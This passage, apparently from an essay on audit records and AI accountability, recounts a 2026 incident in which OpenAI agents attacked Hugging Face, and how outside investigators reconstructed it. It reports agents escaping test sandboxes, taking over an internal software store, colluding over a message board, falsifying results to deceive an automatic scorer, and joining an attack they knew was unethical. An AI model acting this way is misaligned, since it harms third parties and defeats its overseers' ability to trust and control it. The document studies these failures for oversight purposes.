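Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI made the connection four days later, according to its technical report on the incident. Its staff were investigating a separate alert when they found Hugging Face passwords and keys among files that the agents had stored with another company. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them because of the attack. The storage account also appeared in Hugging Face's own investigation. This match is strong evidence because the companies had collected their records separately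 and for different reasons.

OpenAI had received earlier warnings. On 27 June a monitoring tool detected unusual activity, and the staff on duty traced it to agents taking the same cybersecurity test. They advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July, after an outage, staff discovered that agents had taken control of an internal software store. They closed that route and resumed the tests two days later, but the agents soon found another way out. In these cases somebody read the records and found a fault, but the response did not go far enough to prevent the attack. According to OpenAI's report, the leaders responsible for incidents did not understand at the time the significance of messages that agents had been sending one another.

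#### An investigation from inside OpenAI

OpenAI allowed three outsiders to examine its records. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their six days of work at the company's offices. Wijk and Cotra work for METR and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations. They took no payment from OpenAI for the assessment.

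They had about 1.2 million entries from an improvised message board that the agents had used to communicate, and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work, including full reasoning traces. From these they estimated that about 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 of them had joined the attack.

Wijk and colleagues also tested whether the transcripts were complete. They picked 100 messages at random from the board and looked in the transcripts for the actions that had produced them. They concluded that the agents in their collection were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board, but that the transcripts, many of which had small gaps, captured a little over 90% of it. Comparing two records in this way could reveal a missing refusal in the city's log.

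The selection of records affected the investigators' report. On the first two visits, they had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had assembled by searching for signs of the intrusion. For the third, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, including some from the earlier set, using a simple search for agents that had used the board. Wijk and colleagues write that the later visits led them to expand and revise their report significantly.

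The transcripts had other defects. They gave no times for individual actions, so the investigators had to reconstruct them. At least 96 transcripts, or about 7%, contained results that agents had deliberately falsified. The agents believed that an automatic scorer would check their transcripts for cheating, and some were looking for ways to deceive it. Wijk and colleagues found only small and obvious tests, but they could not rule out subtler falsifications. A hash chain protects entries only after they are written, so it would have preserved the false results. A recorder outside the agents' reach might have captured the true ones.

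The records were also hard to read because many transcripts were millions of tokens long. The investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol to search them, at an estimated cost of $400,000 in computing credits. The model made errors and often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. About 5% of the agents in the attack also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. Wijk and colleagues did not notice the model lying about what it had read, but they were not confident that they would have detected such lies.

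#### Why the agents did it

The records established much of what the agents did, but readers disagreed about why. In late July, Fortune (2026) reported that the models had been looking for test answers in Hugging Face's datasets and that they didn't know they were hacking. OpenAI's August report also presented the attack as an attempt to find or steal solutions.

Wijk and colleagues instead concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to solve in the permitted way. They had already worked out how to produce the required answers but believed that the scorer would reject them. Wijk and colleagues also found that agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, but joined because they thought it would help the other agents.

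If the agents were trying to find the answers, a developer could help prevent this by hiding them better. But that would do little to stop agents that already had the answers and were trying to deceive the scorer.

The reasoning traces and the volume of messages about the scorer both support the second reading, but traces can leave out some of what influenced an agent. A researcher told the investigators that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, so the agents may have treated messages from others as instructions. The investigators could not test this because they had no access to the model behind about 95% of the agents, and the causes of the behaviour in training were outside the scope they had agreed with OpenAI. Many agents also stopped running before submitting an answer, so nobody knows how they would have used what they learned.

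According to The Decoder, METR thinks that for a thorough investigation, investigators would need to be able to run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. This goes well beyond reading a log, as does the counterfactual test on claim 48,213.

#### Three months to reach the government

The second incident concerned a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The access took place in June 2026 but was not discovered until August, and the government heard about it in September. A tamper-evident log would not by itself have shortened this delay, because it does not alert anyone. The portal's owner would have needed a monitor that read the records as they arrived, and whoever discovered the access would have needed a deadline for reporting it. The city could set similar deadlines, for example by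 requiring the operator to tell a claimant within a week of discovering that her entry is wrong.

### Publicity and access compared

| Record | Who found the fault | What they could prove | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certificate logs | Google and Ayer | The domain's owner had not authorised the certificate | Browser makers withdrew trust from Symantec |
| DSA database | Academic researchers | A platform's entries and its own report disagreed | No known fine based on the entries |
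| Dutch algorithm register | The national auditor | Most of the AI systems it knew of were missing | Public criticism |
| Hugging Face incident records | The two companies, then three outside investigators | Most of what the agents did | OpenAI shut down the internal research model behind most of the attack and changed its controls |

Publicity helped a great deal in the Symantec case because an outsider could spot the fault in a short entry and confirm it with one question to the domain's owner. Publishing the Hugging Face transcripts would have helped much less, because few people would have had the resources to search them. The transcripts also contained attack methods and credentials that nobody should publish. Access by qualified investigators mattered more in that case. Hugging Face's public announcement on 16 July still helped, since it prompted OpenAI to contact the company the next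 day, before OpenAI suspected its own agents.

The DSA database shows that a large public record and an authority with the power to fine are not enough to ensure correction or sanction. Its readers are capable, but they lack an independent record to prove that a particular entry is false or missing. In both successful investigations, someone other than the suspected party had such a record or could supply the answer. ICANN knew that it had not requested the certificates, and Hugging Face knew which credentials the attackers had used.

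The invented city could have both kinds of reader. The claimant has her payslips and her refusal letter, so she is the best person to check entry 48,213, and the tribunal can reverse the decision. She can't discover that the agent treats informal writers worse than formal ones. The public auditor needs the inputs, the model and a random sample of claims to find that out.

The auditor should also choose the questions. OpenAI set the dates that its investigators could cover, agreed the questions with them and could remove non-public information from their report. The agreed scope excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards. Wijk and colleagues disclosed these limits, and they say that, apart from the redactions they noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. But if an auditor had to agree her questions with the city and they left out back pay, she might examine thousands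 of refusals without learning why the agent refused claim 48,213.
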